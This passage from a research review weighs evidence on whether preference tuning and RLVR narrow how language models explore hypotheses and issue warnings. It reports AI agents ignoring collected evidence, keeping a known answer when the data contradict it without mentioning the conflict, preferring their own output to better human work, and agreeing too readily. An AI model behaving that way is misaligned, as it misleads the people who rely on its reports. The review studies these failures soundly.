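Other results contradict the strong reading of Yue and colleagues, that RLVR adds nothing new. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, describes training for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, with a KL penalty and occasional resets of the reference model. The trained model solved some problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt, and the gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. The starting model might have solved those problems with more attempts, but going from almost never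 solving a problem to often solving it is a practical gain.

Shorter runs can also raise pass@k at moderate values of $k$, so RLVR evidently does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve as it makes the model more reliable. In the entropy experiments, ordinary GRPO raised pass@32 on the 2024 AIME from 37% to 50% for a 7B model and from 42% to 66% for a 14B model.

### The same training from different starting points

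To find out whether a narrow starting model limits later learning, researchers have to vary the starting model and keep the later reinforcement learning the same. Three recent papers do this, but they vary SFT or a substitute for it, not preference tuning. Their results can show whether starting with a narrow model does harm, but they leave open whether preference tuning makes a model narrow.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) changes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) so that it stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% higher than in a recent copy of the model. They update the copy regularly, so the model can still change a lot in small steps. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B assistants on worked mathematics solutions with ordinary or proximal SFT, then applied the same reinforcement learning.

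The proximal versions scored slightly lower than the ordinary SFT versions before reinforcement learning and slightly higher after it. Qwen's average over six mathematics tests rose from 47.0% to 53.3%, compared with 48.0% to 52.4% after ordinary SFT. Llama's rose from 35.9% to 41.8%, compared with 36.8% to 40.5%. The proximal versions also kept higher entropy throughout reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that they explored more. But their final advantage was only about one percentage point, and the paper doesn't report pass@k for these runs. Higher entropy also isn't enough by itself, because removing the 28% limit kept entropy even higher but made training unstable.

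The difference between proximal and ordinary SFT was larger when the later stage was DPO. A Qwen3-4B base model trained with proximal SFT won 11% of comparisons on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard before DPO and 36% afterwards, while one trained with ordinary SFT went from 18% to 27%. Heavy SFT can apparently limit what a model learns from preference tuning, as well as from RLVR.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a narrow start doing harm. It compares ordinary SFT with methods that weight some tokens in the example answers more than others. One earlier method, DFT, weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it, so tokens the model already favors get more weight, become more probable and then get still more weight. PriFT breaks this loop by taking the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model made before SFT. A second version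 uses the frozen copy only to filter out poorly supported tokens.

The table shows results for the Qwen3-8B base model, averaged over five mathematics tests. All four versions went through the same reinforcement learning.

| SFT method | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 55.0% | 42.7% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 57.4% | 39.6% | 59.4% |
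| PriFT, weighted | 36.7% | 63.8% | 46.2% | 70.2% |
| PriFT, filtered | 39.2% | 65.6% | 47.7% | 67.6% |

The DFT model started 13 points ahead of the ordinary SFT model but finished reinforcement learning 3 points behind. In a separate test on another Qwen model, DFT left many next-token choices almost certain, which would give reinforcement learning few alternatives to explore. Pass@16 before reinforcement learning did not indicate a problem, since DFT scored slightly higher than ordinary SFT.

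Ordinary SFT cut the base model's pass@16 from 66% to 55%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 70%, level with the best PriFT result. A loss of range at one stage can therefore be temporary. The researchers did not run the same reinforcement learning directly on the base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether skipping SFT would have been better.

PriFT is also a poor way to teach a model new, unusual hypotheses, although it preserves alternatives that were already likely under the original model. If an example answer names a runaway reaction and the original model gave that token a 2% probability, the weighted version gives it a weight of only 0.02.

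In *ExpRL*, Xiang and colleagues used problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 64 attempts. They prepared the model in several ways, then trained every version with the same pass-or-fail reward. One preparation method, ExpRL, is reinforcement learning with partial credit. A judge model scores the progress of each attempt by comparing it with a human-written solution, which the model being trained is not shown. One variant of ExpRL scores the whole attempt, and another scores each step. In self-distillation, another preparation method, the teacher is a copy of the model that is given the solution.

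The averages below cover four sets of competition problems.

| Preparation | Pass@1 before final RL | Pass@16 before final RL | Pass@1 after final RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | 4.8% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 44.0% | 69.0% | 48.2% |
| Self-distillation | 41.8% | 67.4% | 48.8% |
| ExpRL, whole attempt | 46.4% | 71.0% | 51.9% |
| ExpRL, each step | 46.6% | 70.3% | 51.3% |

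The model's pass@1 was 42.5% before any preparation, so SFT on human solutions made it much worse, and 500 further steps of reinforcement learning didn't undo this. The model lost basic competence as well as range. The comparison between GRPO and self-distillation is better evidence about exploration. GRPO started ahead on both measures but had lost much more entropy, and self-distillation finished level with it or slightly ahead. ExpRL's advantage is harder to attribute to exploration, because ExpRL gave the model a better start on every measure.

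### When fine-tuning makes exploration possible

A model must be able to produce valid attempts before it can explore. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to complete tasks with software tools that often failed on the first call, rewarding it for trying low-privilege tools before more powerful ones. When they applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the reward fell to almost zero and stayed there. After SFT on about 2,000 example conversations, GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum. The researchers suspect that the model without SFT rarely produced well-formed tool calls, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

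They call the model that failed as a starting point a raw pretrained model, but it is a released reasoning model that had already been post-trained. Its general post-training had not given it the practice it needed with this particular format.

The evidence from business process modeling is more mixed. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two assistants to turn written descriptions into formal diagrams. With a reward that weighted three kinds of quality equally, Llama 3.1 8B produced 102 valid diagrams out of 105 when it had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning, and 88 when it didn't. Its diagrams also followed the notation's rules much better with SFT. For Qwen 2.5 14B, SFT made little difference to how well the diagrams followed the rules and slightly reduced how faithfully they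 matched the descriptions.

Rombach and colleagues call SFT indispensable for Llama, but some of their other results contradict this. When the reward put extra weight on faithfulness, Llama produced 93 valid diagrams without SFT and 38 with it. They trained each combination only once, so chance could explain some of these reversals.

Reinforcement learning that starts from a lower-entropy model can still produce a better final model if SFT adds enough skill. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning models, compares three ways to train a 24B assistant. On the 2024 AIME, SFT on solutions from a larger model gave a pass@1 of 65.4%, reinforcement learning alone gave 65.8%, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave 70.7%, although the SFT model's answers had far lower entropy when reinforcement learning began. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers, however,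 the combined version scored 83.3% and SFT alone scored 90.0%, a gap of only two problems on the 30-problem test.

### Starting before or after preference tuning

Two open projects address the question more directly by starting RLVR from checkpoints taken before and after DPO. In the *Tülu 3* report, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that the SFT and DPO checkpoints could reach the same reward in training, but the SFT checkpoint had to move further from its starting probabilities to get there. The stronger DPO checkpoint usually led to better test scores. Ettinger and colleagues made a similar comparison for Olmo 3 Think and also found that the DPO checkpoint was the better starting point.

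These results count against the idea that preference tuning generally severely limits later reinforcement learning, but they are weaker evidence about rare solutions. A DPO model can finish with a higher average because it solves common kinds of problem more reliably, even if it has lost a few unusual approaches. The Think line was also already narrow after SFT. A better test would take problems that the SFT checkpoint solved in, say, 1% of its attempts, and compare how many the model learned to solve when reinforcement learning started from the SFT checkpoint and when it started from the DPO checkpoint.

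Reinforcement learning also works well on many models already tuned as assistants. *Magistral* reports that reinforcement learning raised Mistral Medium 3's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME from 27% to 74%, without an intermediate stage of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which began reinforcement learning from a base model, reached 71%. The two models differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but Mistral Medium 3's earlier tuning did not prevent a large improvement.

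Mathematics tasks may underestimate how much preference tuning limits exploration, because preference judges have little reason to dislike a correct but unfamiliar proof step. If judges dislike alarming diagnoses, preference tuning could suppress the runaway answer much more than unusual algebra. None of these training runs used a diagnostic task of that kind.

### How developers keep exploration up

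The most common method raises a limit in PPO and GRPO. Both algorithms stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the probability passes a set multiple of its value before the update, often 1.2. A token at 1% can rise to about 1.2%, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. Raising the limit to 1.28 gives rare tokens more room. If every update reached the limit, a token would need 22 updates to climb from 1% to 50% with a limit of 1.2, and 16 with a limit of 1.28.

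Mistral's researchers adjusted the upper limit between 1.26 and 1.28 to keep entropy stable, and raised it to 1.3 for the small model that had begun with SFT. They also tried rewarding entropy directly, but dropped it because, with the same setting, entropy fell when the training data contained only mathematics and rose sharply when the data also included code. Telling the model in the prompt to be "as casual and as long as you want" also increased its entropy.

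The higher limit doesn't remove the effect of a bad starting point. The proximal SFT and PriFT experiments both used a reinforcement learning method designed around the higher limit, and different starting points still led to different results.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used their entropy formula to build a more selective control, which leaves tokens with an unusually large effect on entropy out of the update. In their main tests, it did this only for wrong answers. For the 7B model, the better of two versions raised pass@32 on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, again a difference of two problems. On a set of 500 problems, its pass@8 rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. The 14B model's average accuracy on that set rose from 53% to 62%, but its pass@8 rose only from 84.0% to 86.6%. More exploration during training thus improved reliability at least as much as it widened the range of problems the models could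 solve.

Another approach pays more for rare correct answers, as in the modified GRPO that widened coverage on *HypoSpace*. In the idealized model that Sinha and colleagues analyze, this makes the answers settle at shares proportional to their rewards,

$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k},$$

so three equally good explanations would each end up with a third of the attempts, whatever their shares at the start. In practice, an explanation that never appears in any group gets no bonus.

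Partial credit can help before the first full success. In the reactor case, a judge could reward an attempt for noticing that the temperature is rising faster and faster, even if it then blames the pump. During ExpRL's preparation stage, the version that scored each step was the fastest at reducing the number of problems with no correct attempts. But the judge needs a correct reference solution. When a 4B judge sorted correct from incorrect attempts at mathematics problems, its average error rate was 18% with the right reference solution, 39% with no reference, and 50% with a solution to a different problem. There is no reference solution for a fault that no engineer has yet diagnosed.

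## Observation: AI systems as research partners

Scientists already use fully trained AI systems to work on open questions. Their experience shows how tuned models behave in real research, but it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because companies don't deploy an untuned copy of the same system for comparison. If an AI research assistant keeps proposing familiar ideas, the habit may come from preference tuning, from another training stage, or from the published literature that the base model learned to predict.

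### The case for using base models

Some early users of OpenAI's GPT-3 models thought the base model was the better research partner. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) compares the base model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied each time, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer. It often assigned its next word a probability above 99%. The base model's replies varied widely. When janus rewrote the middle of a reply and let text-davinci-002 continue, it usually returned to the same ending, in one case word for word. If a model treated the reactor example this way, it would end by recommending a sensor check regardless of what it had written before.

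The post originally blamed RLHF. janus later corrected this after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. For months janus had discussed the model with dozens of people, and none had questioned the assumption. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and that the model had collapsed more than the RLHF models, some of which had higher entropy than base models. A widely discussed early example of collapse therefore came from SFT. But people's preferences may still have narrowed the model indirectly, because OpenAI used human ratings to select the training examples.

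*Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) proposes that AI safety researchers use base models through Loom, a tool that displays many continuations of a text as a branching tree. The researcher decides which branches to keep. Kees and janus argue that fine-tuning and RLHF narrow what a researcher can get from a model. The developers of a mass-market assistant have to prevent terrible answers, so they work on its worst outputs. A researcher who can discard bad ideas cares more about the best ones, and widely varied outputs are more likely to include very good ideas.

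Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose experts rate a tuned model's ideas 6 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a base model's ideas 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a researcher who reads one idea from each model should prefer the tuned one. With seven ideas from each, the models' best ideas would be about equally good. With 100 from each, the base model's best idea would score about 9.0 and the tuned model's about 7.3.

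The researcher has to read all 100 ideas and recognize the best one, which takes time and expertise. The base model's good ideas also need to be more varied than the tuned model's, but Shypula and colleagues found more variety among the usable answers of preference-tuned models. *Cyborgism* relies on janus's experience working with GPT models, not on a controlled comparison.

### Agreeable assistants and scientific consensus

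Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, has a different complaint about finished assistants. In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model* and an interview with Fortune (2025), he argues that today's models produce plausible answers but don't ask original scientific questions, so the industry may be building "yes-men" rather than a new Einstein.

Agreeing too readily and failing to ask questions are separate problems. Preference tuning could well contribute to excessive agreement, as research on sycophancy suggests. But nothing in particular leads a base model to generate original questions either, since it just continues the text it receives.

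Bisht and colleagues list preference tuning as one of four obstacles to AI systems making discoveries on their own. They also argue that people steer AI toward easily measured problems, that published papers leave out failed experiments and unwritten laboratory skills, and that benchmarks reward single predictions over long investigations. Their running example is the search for a solid material that conducts lithium ions in a battery. Two families of materials, LLZO and NASICON, dominate the literature, so a base model probably favors them already. Experts who judge answers during preference tuning know the same literature and could strengthen that bias.

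The argument is plausible and matches what typicality bias would predict, but the evidence behind it is less specific. Bisht and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues as showing that tuning moves answers toward the judges' consensus. That experiment measured how similar a model's summaries were to one another, not whose views they matched. Bisht and colleagues also cite a test of how well people and models produce words with unrelated meanings. Leading models scored below the average of the top half of people, so they may still have outscored most people.

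They add that a model can inherit such a bias from a preference-tuned teacher without anyone noticing. In an experiment they cite, a student model picked up its teacher's tendencies from training only on number sequences the teacher had written, so reading the training examples would not have revealed the problem.

Bisht and colleagues also answer several objections, including the view that larger models and better software will solve the problem. They argue that a larger model trained toward consensus would produce the same ideas more fluently, and that adding AI critics only reorders the ideas a model has already proposed. The claim about critics is too strong if the model makes enough attempts, because a critic could pick out a good idea that appeared only once in a thousand tries.

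Another objection is that human scientists are biased too. Bisht and colleagues think the fair comparison is with science as a whole, where rivals try to refute one another. If different companies' models propose similar hypotheses, as they found, consulting a second AI system provides little of this correction. But one of their own examples shows how slowly scientists can correct themselves. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. He faced years of hostility and received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a statistical model would have discarded the observation, as many human experts wanted to.

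### How agents treat the evidence they collect

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI agents behave during an investigation. An agent is a model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop. The study covered more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains, with agents that used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. In some tasks, agents had to identify unknown metal ions in a solution, infer hidden circuits from resistance measurements, or work out the structures of molecules. Other tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a simulation.

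The researchers analyzed the reasoning in a sample of runs where the agents had written out their thoughts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, an update or a commitment, and marked how the steps depended on one another. On 25 runs, its labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time.

| Pattern | Share of sampled runs |
|---|---|
| The agent collected evidence and ignored it | 68% |
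| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 68% is the share of runs in which the pattern occurred, not the share of evidence that agents ignored, and a long run has more chances to include it. The 26% doesn't imply that agents wrongly held on to their beliefs in the other 74%, because an agent whose first hypothesis was correct had nothing to revise. There was also no comparison with human scientists on the same tasks.

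Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason in the same way whatever the task requires, but their figures suggest some adaptation. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on procedural tasks and 60% of runs on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. More worrying for unusual hypotheses, agents left at least one hypothesis untested in 63% of runs on the latter tasks. Such an agent might write that a runaway reaction was possible and then never ask for a second temperature reading.

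The researchers attribute these failures to the "base model", meaning the language model inside the agent rather than the software around it. All three models had been post-trained. In a statistical model of success on the tasks, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of software for 1.5%. The comparison included only two kinds of software, so a better design might still make more difference.

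They also tried giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved results on some procedural tasks. On the ion and molecule tasks, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, so a bad start was not their main problem. None of this shows what preference tuning contributed. An agent built on an untuned model might ignore just as much evidence, or fail to use the tools at all.

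### When the evidence disappears or reverses

A correct answer doesn't prove that an agent used its data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested this with 18 questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. They made altered versions of each dataset. One had harmless changes such as shuffled cells, one lacked the evidence for the correct answer, and one supported a different answer.

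Agents running Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data supported a different answer, the agents switched to it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In just 41% of cases, an agent answered correctly at first, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it reversed.

In one run, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels), from the data, then asked the agent which gene identifies those cells. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

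Trusting established knowledge over one strange dataset can be reasonable. If an agent is 99% sure of an answer and the data are ten times likelier if that answer is wrong, then by Bayes' rule it should still be about 91% sure. But a careful scientist would mention the conflict, and most runs that kept the original answer did not. In the reactor example, a similar agent would keep blaming the sensor after a second thermometer had confirmed the heat, and would not tell the operator about the second reading.

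Zhang and Li tested whether prior knowledge was the cause by replacing the gene names with meaningless labels in ten tasks. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyze surprising data, but they often gave it less weight than what they already knew.

Models learn facts about genes mainly by predicting text, so this resistance to surprising evidence probably starts before preference tuning. Tuning might strengthen it or make a model less likely to mention the conflict, but the experiment compares only finished models. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate on the original questions, at 87%, but met all three conditions most often, in 56% of cases. Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but met the conditions in only 31% of cases.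 More knowledge may therefore make a model less responsive to evidence that contradicts what it knows.

The way people ask and grade questions also contributes. When the decisive evidence was missing, agents reported in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. Offering "the provided data are insufficient" as an option more than halved the credit agents received for sticking to the original answer.

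Nearly nine times in ten, AI judges that had the original answer key preferred runs that ignored the reversed evidence to runs that followed it. Preference tuning on such judgments would reward models for ignoring surprising evidence. Instructing the judges to grade whether the answer followed from the data largely reversed their preference.

### Making agents record their hypotheses

Another remedy is to make an agent record how probable it considers each hypothesis. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, gave an agent running GPT-5.5 a register for its hypotheses. The agent enters each hypothesis with a probability, attaches the results of its tests, and states a new probability after each result. The software rejects any change in probability without evidence. It lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only at 80% or higher and as refuted only at 20%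 or lower.

The agent investigated which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favors, and why. In one run it proposed 16 hypotheses and reached a decision on every one, setting some aside as untestable or superseded. Across three such research questions, the agent gave the hypotheses it proposed from scratch an average starting probability of 35%. A fully post-trained model was therefore willing to pursue ideas it considered more likely false than true. It also gave up some conventional ideas. For example, it lowered the probability of a textbook explanation from 50% to 14% after testing it.

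A second agent, with planning software but no register, never explicitly stated a belief and then revised it. This comparison partly shows that an agent uses a tool when it has one, and it is based on three runs of each agent. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not test whether the register led to more accurate conclusions. The agent with the register also judged for itself whether its evidence was trustworthy. No hypothesis that started above 70% was overturned, and the researchers acknowledge that the agent may not have tested its favored hypotheses rigorously enough.

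The reactor would also need different thresholds. If the hypothesis of a runaway enters the register at 2%, it is far below the level at which the agent may call a hypothesis refuted, so the probability rule doesn't make the agent test it first. The operator would need a rule that also accounts for how much damage a missed runaway could do.

### First attempts on real research work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer versions of those two (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research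 work, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

A model's first idea is usually one of its most common, so a narrow default range of ideas does more harm when users rely on the first attempt. Asking for ten ideas partly fixes this. But if the model then chooses among the ten, its poor judgment of quality could eliminate the unusual one.

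The comparison pits models against skilled employees, so it doesn't show that tuning caused the weakness. A base model would probably do worse on most of these tasks, since it often fails to follow instructions. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 controlled study by Bianchi and colleagues in which people and AI working together produced the best research, and quality declined under full automation. That result supports keeping a person involved, as *Cyborgism* recommends, whether or not the model is tuned.

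### Solutions to open problems

Despite these weaknesses, heavily tuned models helped solve open problems in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that combines years of work on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and that has helped solve long-open mathematics problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

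These solutions are weaker evidence about a model's willingness to entertain unusual hypotheses, because a finished solution doesn't show how many other approaches the model tried first or whether the one that worked was unusual. People had already posed the problems, so solving them doesn't count against Wolf's complaint that AI doesn't ask original questions.

A long search can make up for a model's very narrow range of default answers if a program checks the results. Suppose only one approach leads to a proof, and tuning has cut the model's chance of trying it from 2% to one in 7,300, the same reduction that judges' mild dislike caused for the runaway answer. To have a 95% chance of trying the approach at least once, the model would need 149 attempts before tuning and about 22,000 afterwards. A proof checker automatically verifies every step, so it rejects failed attempts and accepts any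 valid proof, however strange it looks. A company can therefore make up the difference with more computing.

### When checking takes months

For this reason, Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument. They point out that in materials science, a quantum-mechanical simulation takes hours and only roughly indicates whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and scientists then have to interpret the result. The table shows how long the same numbers of attempts would take to check one after another, using an illustrative time for each kind of check.

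| Kind of check | Time for one | 149 attempts | 22,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | 10 seconds | 25 minutes | 2.5 days |
| Quantum-mechanical simulation | 5 hours | 1 month | 13 years |
| Making and measuring a material | 2 months | 25 years | 3,700 years |

Parallel work would shorten all of these times, but adding laboratories costs far more than adding computers. A laboratory can also skip repeated ideas, so the four reactor causes need at most four investigations, however often the model names the sensor. The table applies when almost every attempt is a new candidate, as with proofs or chemical compositions. Scientists then have to choose which candidates to test. If a tuned model both proposes and ranks them, its bias can work against an unusual candidate at both steps.

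Slow testing is a problem even for AI systems without preference tuning. Google DeepMind's GNoME, which is not a language model, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Bisht and colleagues report that scientists had independently made 736 of them by the time the work was published. Bisht and colleagues propose using detailed physical simulations to train scientific AI systems. These simulations would provide some of the fast feedback that proof checkers give mathematicians. A reactor simulator could test whether a runaway would produce the observed temperatures, if its equations covered the reaction involved.

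### Effects on scientists and their fields

If many scientists rely on similar AI tools, a field could narrow even as each scientist becomes more productive. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of 41.3 million research papers by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But it also found that AI adoption shrank the range of topics scientists studied by 4.6% and reduced their engagement with one another by 22%.

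Preference tuning can't explain much of this, because the analysis covers machine learning in general, not just chatbots. A simpler explanation, suggested by Bisht and colleagues, is that AI methods need large amounts of convenient data, so researchers who use them move toward topics that have it. Scientists who adopt AI may also have differed from their colleagues beforehand, which would account for some of their extra papers and citations.

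AI may also let scientists propose hypotheses faster than they can test them. The new hypotheses could be small variations on one idea, but having more of them still makes the choice of what to test more important. A scientist with 50 hypotheses and time for five experiments could have an excellent unusual idea on the list and never test it. If that scientist asks a model which five to try first, the model's ranking may matter more than its ability to come up with the idea.

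## Evidence on warnings: unlikely but dangerous possibilities

A scientist with time for only five experiments might sensibly start with the most likely hypotheses. A reactor operator who did the same would check last for a runaway, the only one of the four causes that could destroy the plant. A best guess depends only on which cause is most probable, but whether to warn about a cause also depends on how much harm it would do and how easily someone could rule it out.

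### When a warning is worth giving

Let $p$ be the credence in a danger, $H$ the harm it would do if nobody caught it, and $c$ the cost of checking. If the check would catch the danger in time, a warning is worth giving when

$$pH > c.$$

Suppose a runaway would do 1,000 units of harm and the inconvenience of a second thermometer reading counts as 5 units. The model should then warn if its credence in a runaway is above 0.5%, the point at which the expected harm equals the inconvenience of checking. At a credence of 2%, the expected harm is 20 units, four times the inconvenience, so the model should warn. If typicality bias had cut the credence to 0.07%, the expected harm would be only 0.7 units, and by the same rule the model should not warn.

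The model's best guess is the sensor on both sides of that threshold, so a test of best guesses would not detect the change. Even a slight dislike of the runaway answer among judges can push it below the threshold. With ideal preference tuning at β = 0.1, a reward 0.14 lower than that of the other causes lowers the frequency of the runaway answer from 2% to 0.5%. Judges with that preference would choose another cause over the runaway 53.5% of the time. As before, this treats answer frequencies as credences, which may be wrong.

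Most justified warnings turn out to be unnecessary. At 2%, an average of 49 in 50 operators who check for a runaway will not find one, but their 50 checks cost 250 in total and prevent about 1,000 units of harm. Warnings about much less likely dangers can be wasteful. If a model lists twenty dangers in every reply, each with a credence of 0.1% and the same harm and cost as before, checking them all costs 100 and prevents only 20 units of harm on average. An operator who learns to skip such lists may also skip the warning about a runaway. A good test must therefore count unjustified warnings as well as missed dangers.

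### What judges reward

Preference judges could make a model either less or more willing to warn about unlikely dangers. They might find a warning about a runaway alarming or far-fetched when a faulty sensor is much more likely. Or they might reward caution and long lists of caveats, because someone comparing two replies doesn't have to carry out the recommended checks.

Some evidence supports the first pressure. Researchers found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, which would count against most honest warnings about improbable dangers. Judges who prefer agreement could also discourage warnings that contradict the user. But neither finding comes from a test of warnings.

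The evidence that training rewards caution is less direct. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five finished models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They measured premature closure, which in medicine means settling on a conclusion before gathering enough information. The models answered 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

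The models committed too early in 5% to 36% of cases, depending on the model, when a question was vague but sounded urgent, and in 73% to 96% when it was vague and sounded harmless. Handler and colleagues suggest that training data and alignment may contain more examples of obvious urgency. If so, training may have taught models to be cautious mainly when the user already sounds worried. An operator who mentions that the reactor is "running a little hot" might then get no warning. But the experiment compares only finished models, so it can't show which training stage produced the pattern.

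The study found little sign of excessive caution. When a question contained enough information for a direct answer, the models asked for more details or referred the user to a doctor only 3.5% of the time on average. Telling them to be more careful reduced premature closure by 4 to 8 percentage points without raising that rate. However, the measure doesn't count unnecessary caveats in replies that answer directly.

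Premature closure in this experiment also doesn't always mean considering too few explanations. When asked about recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice, and scored 0.08. When told to be careful, it mentioned causes only briefly, urged the patient to see a healthcare provider, and explained when to seek emergency care, and scored 0.75. Here the graders rewarded useful advice about what to do next more than a wide range of hypotheses.

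### Difficult diagnoses

Medicine provides the best-studied examples because doctors often eventually establish the true diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only the findings the doctor or system asks for.

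Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five roles. One role keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. Another acts as devil's advocate, looking for contrary evidence and tests that could refute the leading diagnosis.

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians who couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

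These results are strong evidence against the idea that post-training leaves models unable to reach unusual diagnoses. But the cases include common diseases such as Covid-19 pneumonia, so 83% is not a success rate for rare diseases. The physicians also worked alone, while hospitals refer such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms, because the *New England Journal* cases include no healthy patients or patients with harmless conditions. A system that suspected an unusual disease in every patient might do well on these cases but badly in a family doctor's office.

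The benchmark also grades best guesses rather than warnings. Its scoring guide counts a diagnosis as wrong if it adds an unrelated disease to the correct one. A doctor who wrote "probably a pulled muscle, but rule out a heart attack" could lose the point for mentioning the heart attack. Developers who used such a score as a training reward could teach a model to leave warnings out.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that tested an OpenAI reasoning model on records of real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suspected that the patient's illness was explained by a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

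### Dangers a model does not think of

A model may miss a disease because it never lists the disease as a candidate or because it rates the disease as too improbable. Researchers can partly separate these failures by supplying the missing candidates. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes RareScale, a method that uses a smaller specialized model to give GPT-4o a list of rare candidates. GPT-4o included the correct disease among its top five diagnoses more often with this list than without it. Results were worse when GPT-4o wrote the list itself.

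GPT-4o could therefore recognize that some diseases it had not proposed were plausible. The researchers add that it may have no information about others, in which case no prompt would lead it to propose them.

Different models also miss different diseases. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system that draws on differences in how several language models reason. On patients' first visits, the system ranked the correct disease first in 26% to 51% of the cases that each individual model had misdiagnosed, but in only 15.3% of the cases that at least ten models had missed. Consulting a second model may therefore help with diagnosis more than the similarity of models' research proposals would suggest, although many models miss some of the same cases.

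A model that settles on a diagnosis too early can miss an emergency. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a patient with acute leukemia whom the model Kimi K2 Thinking immediately diagnosed with septic shock from pneumonia. It ordered no laboratory tests and offered no alternative diagnoses, although its instructions said that the benchmark was about blood diseases. The case illustrates this error, known as premature closure, but a single example doesn't show how often models make it.

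Preference tuning is not necessarily the cause of such failures. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* compared four models on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and on a rare disease. The models did well on the common disease and much worse on the rare one. The researchers attribute this partly to how often each disease appears in training data. A base model would have the same disadvantage.

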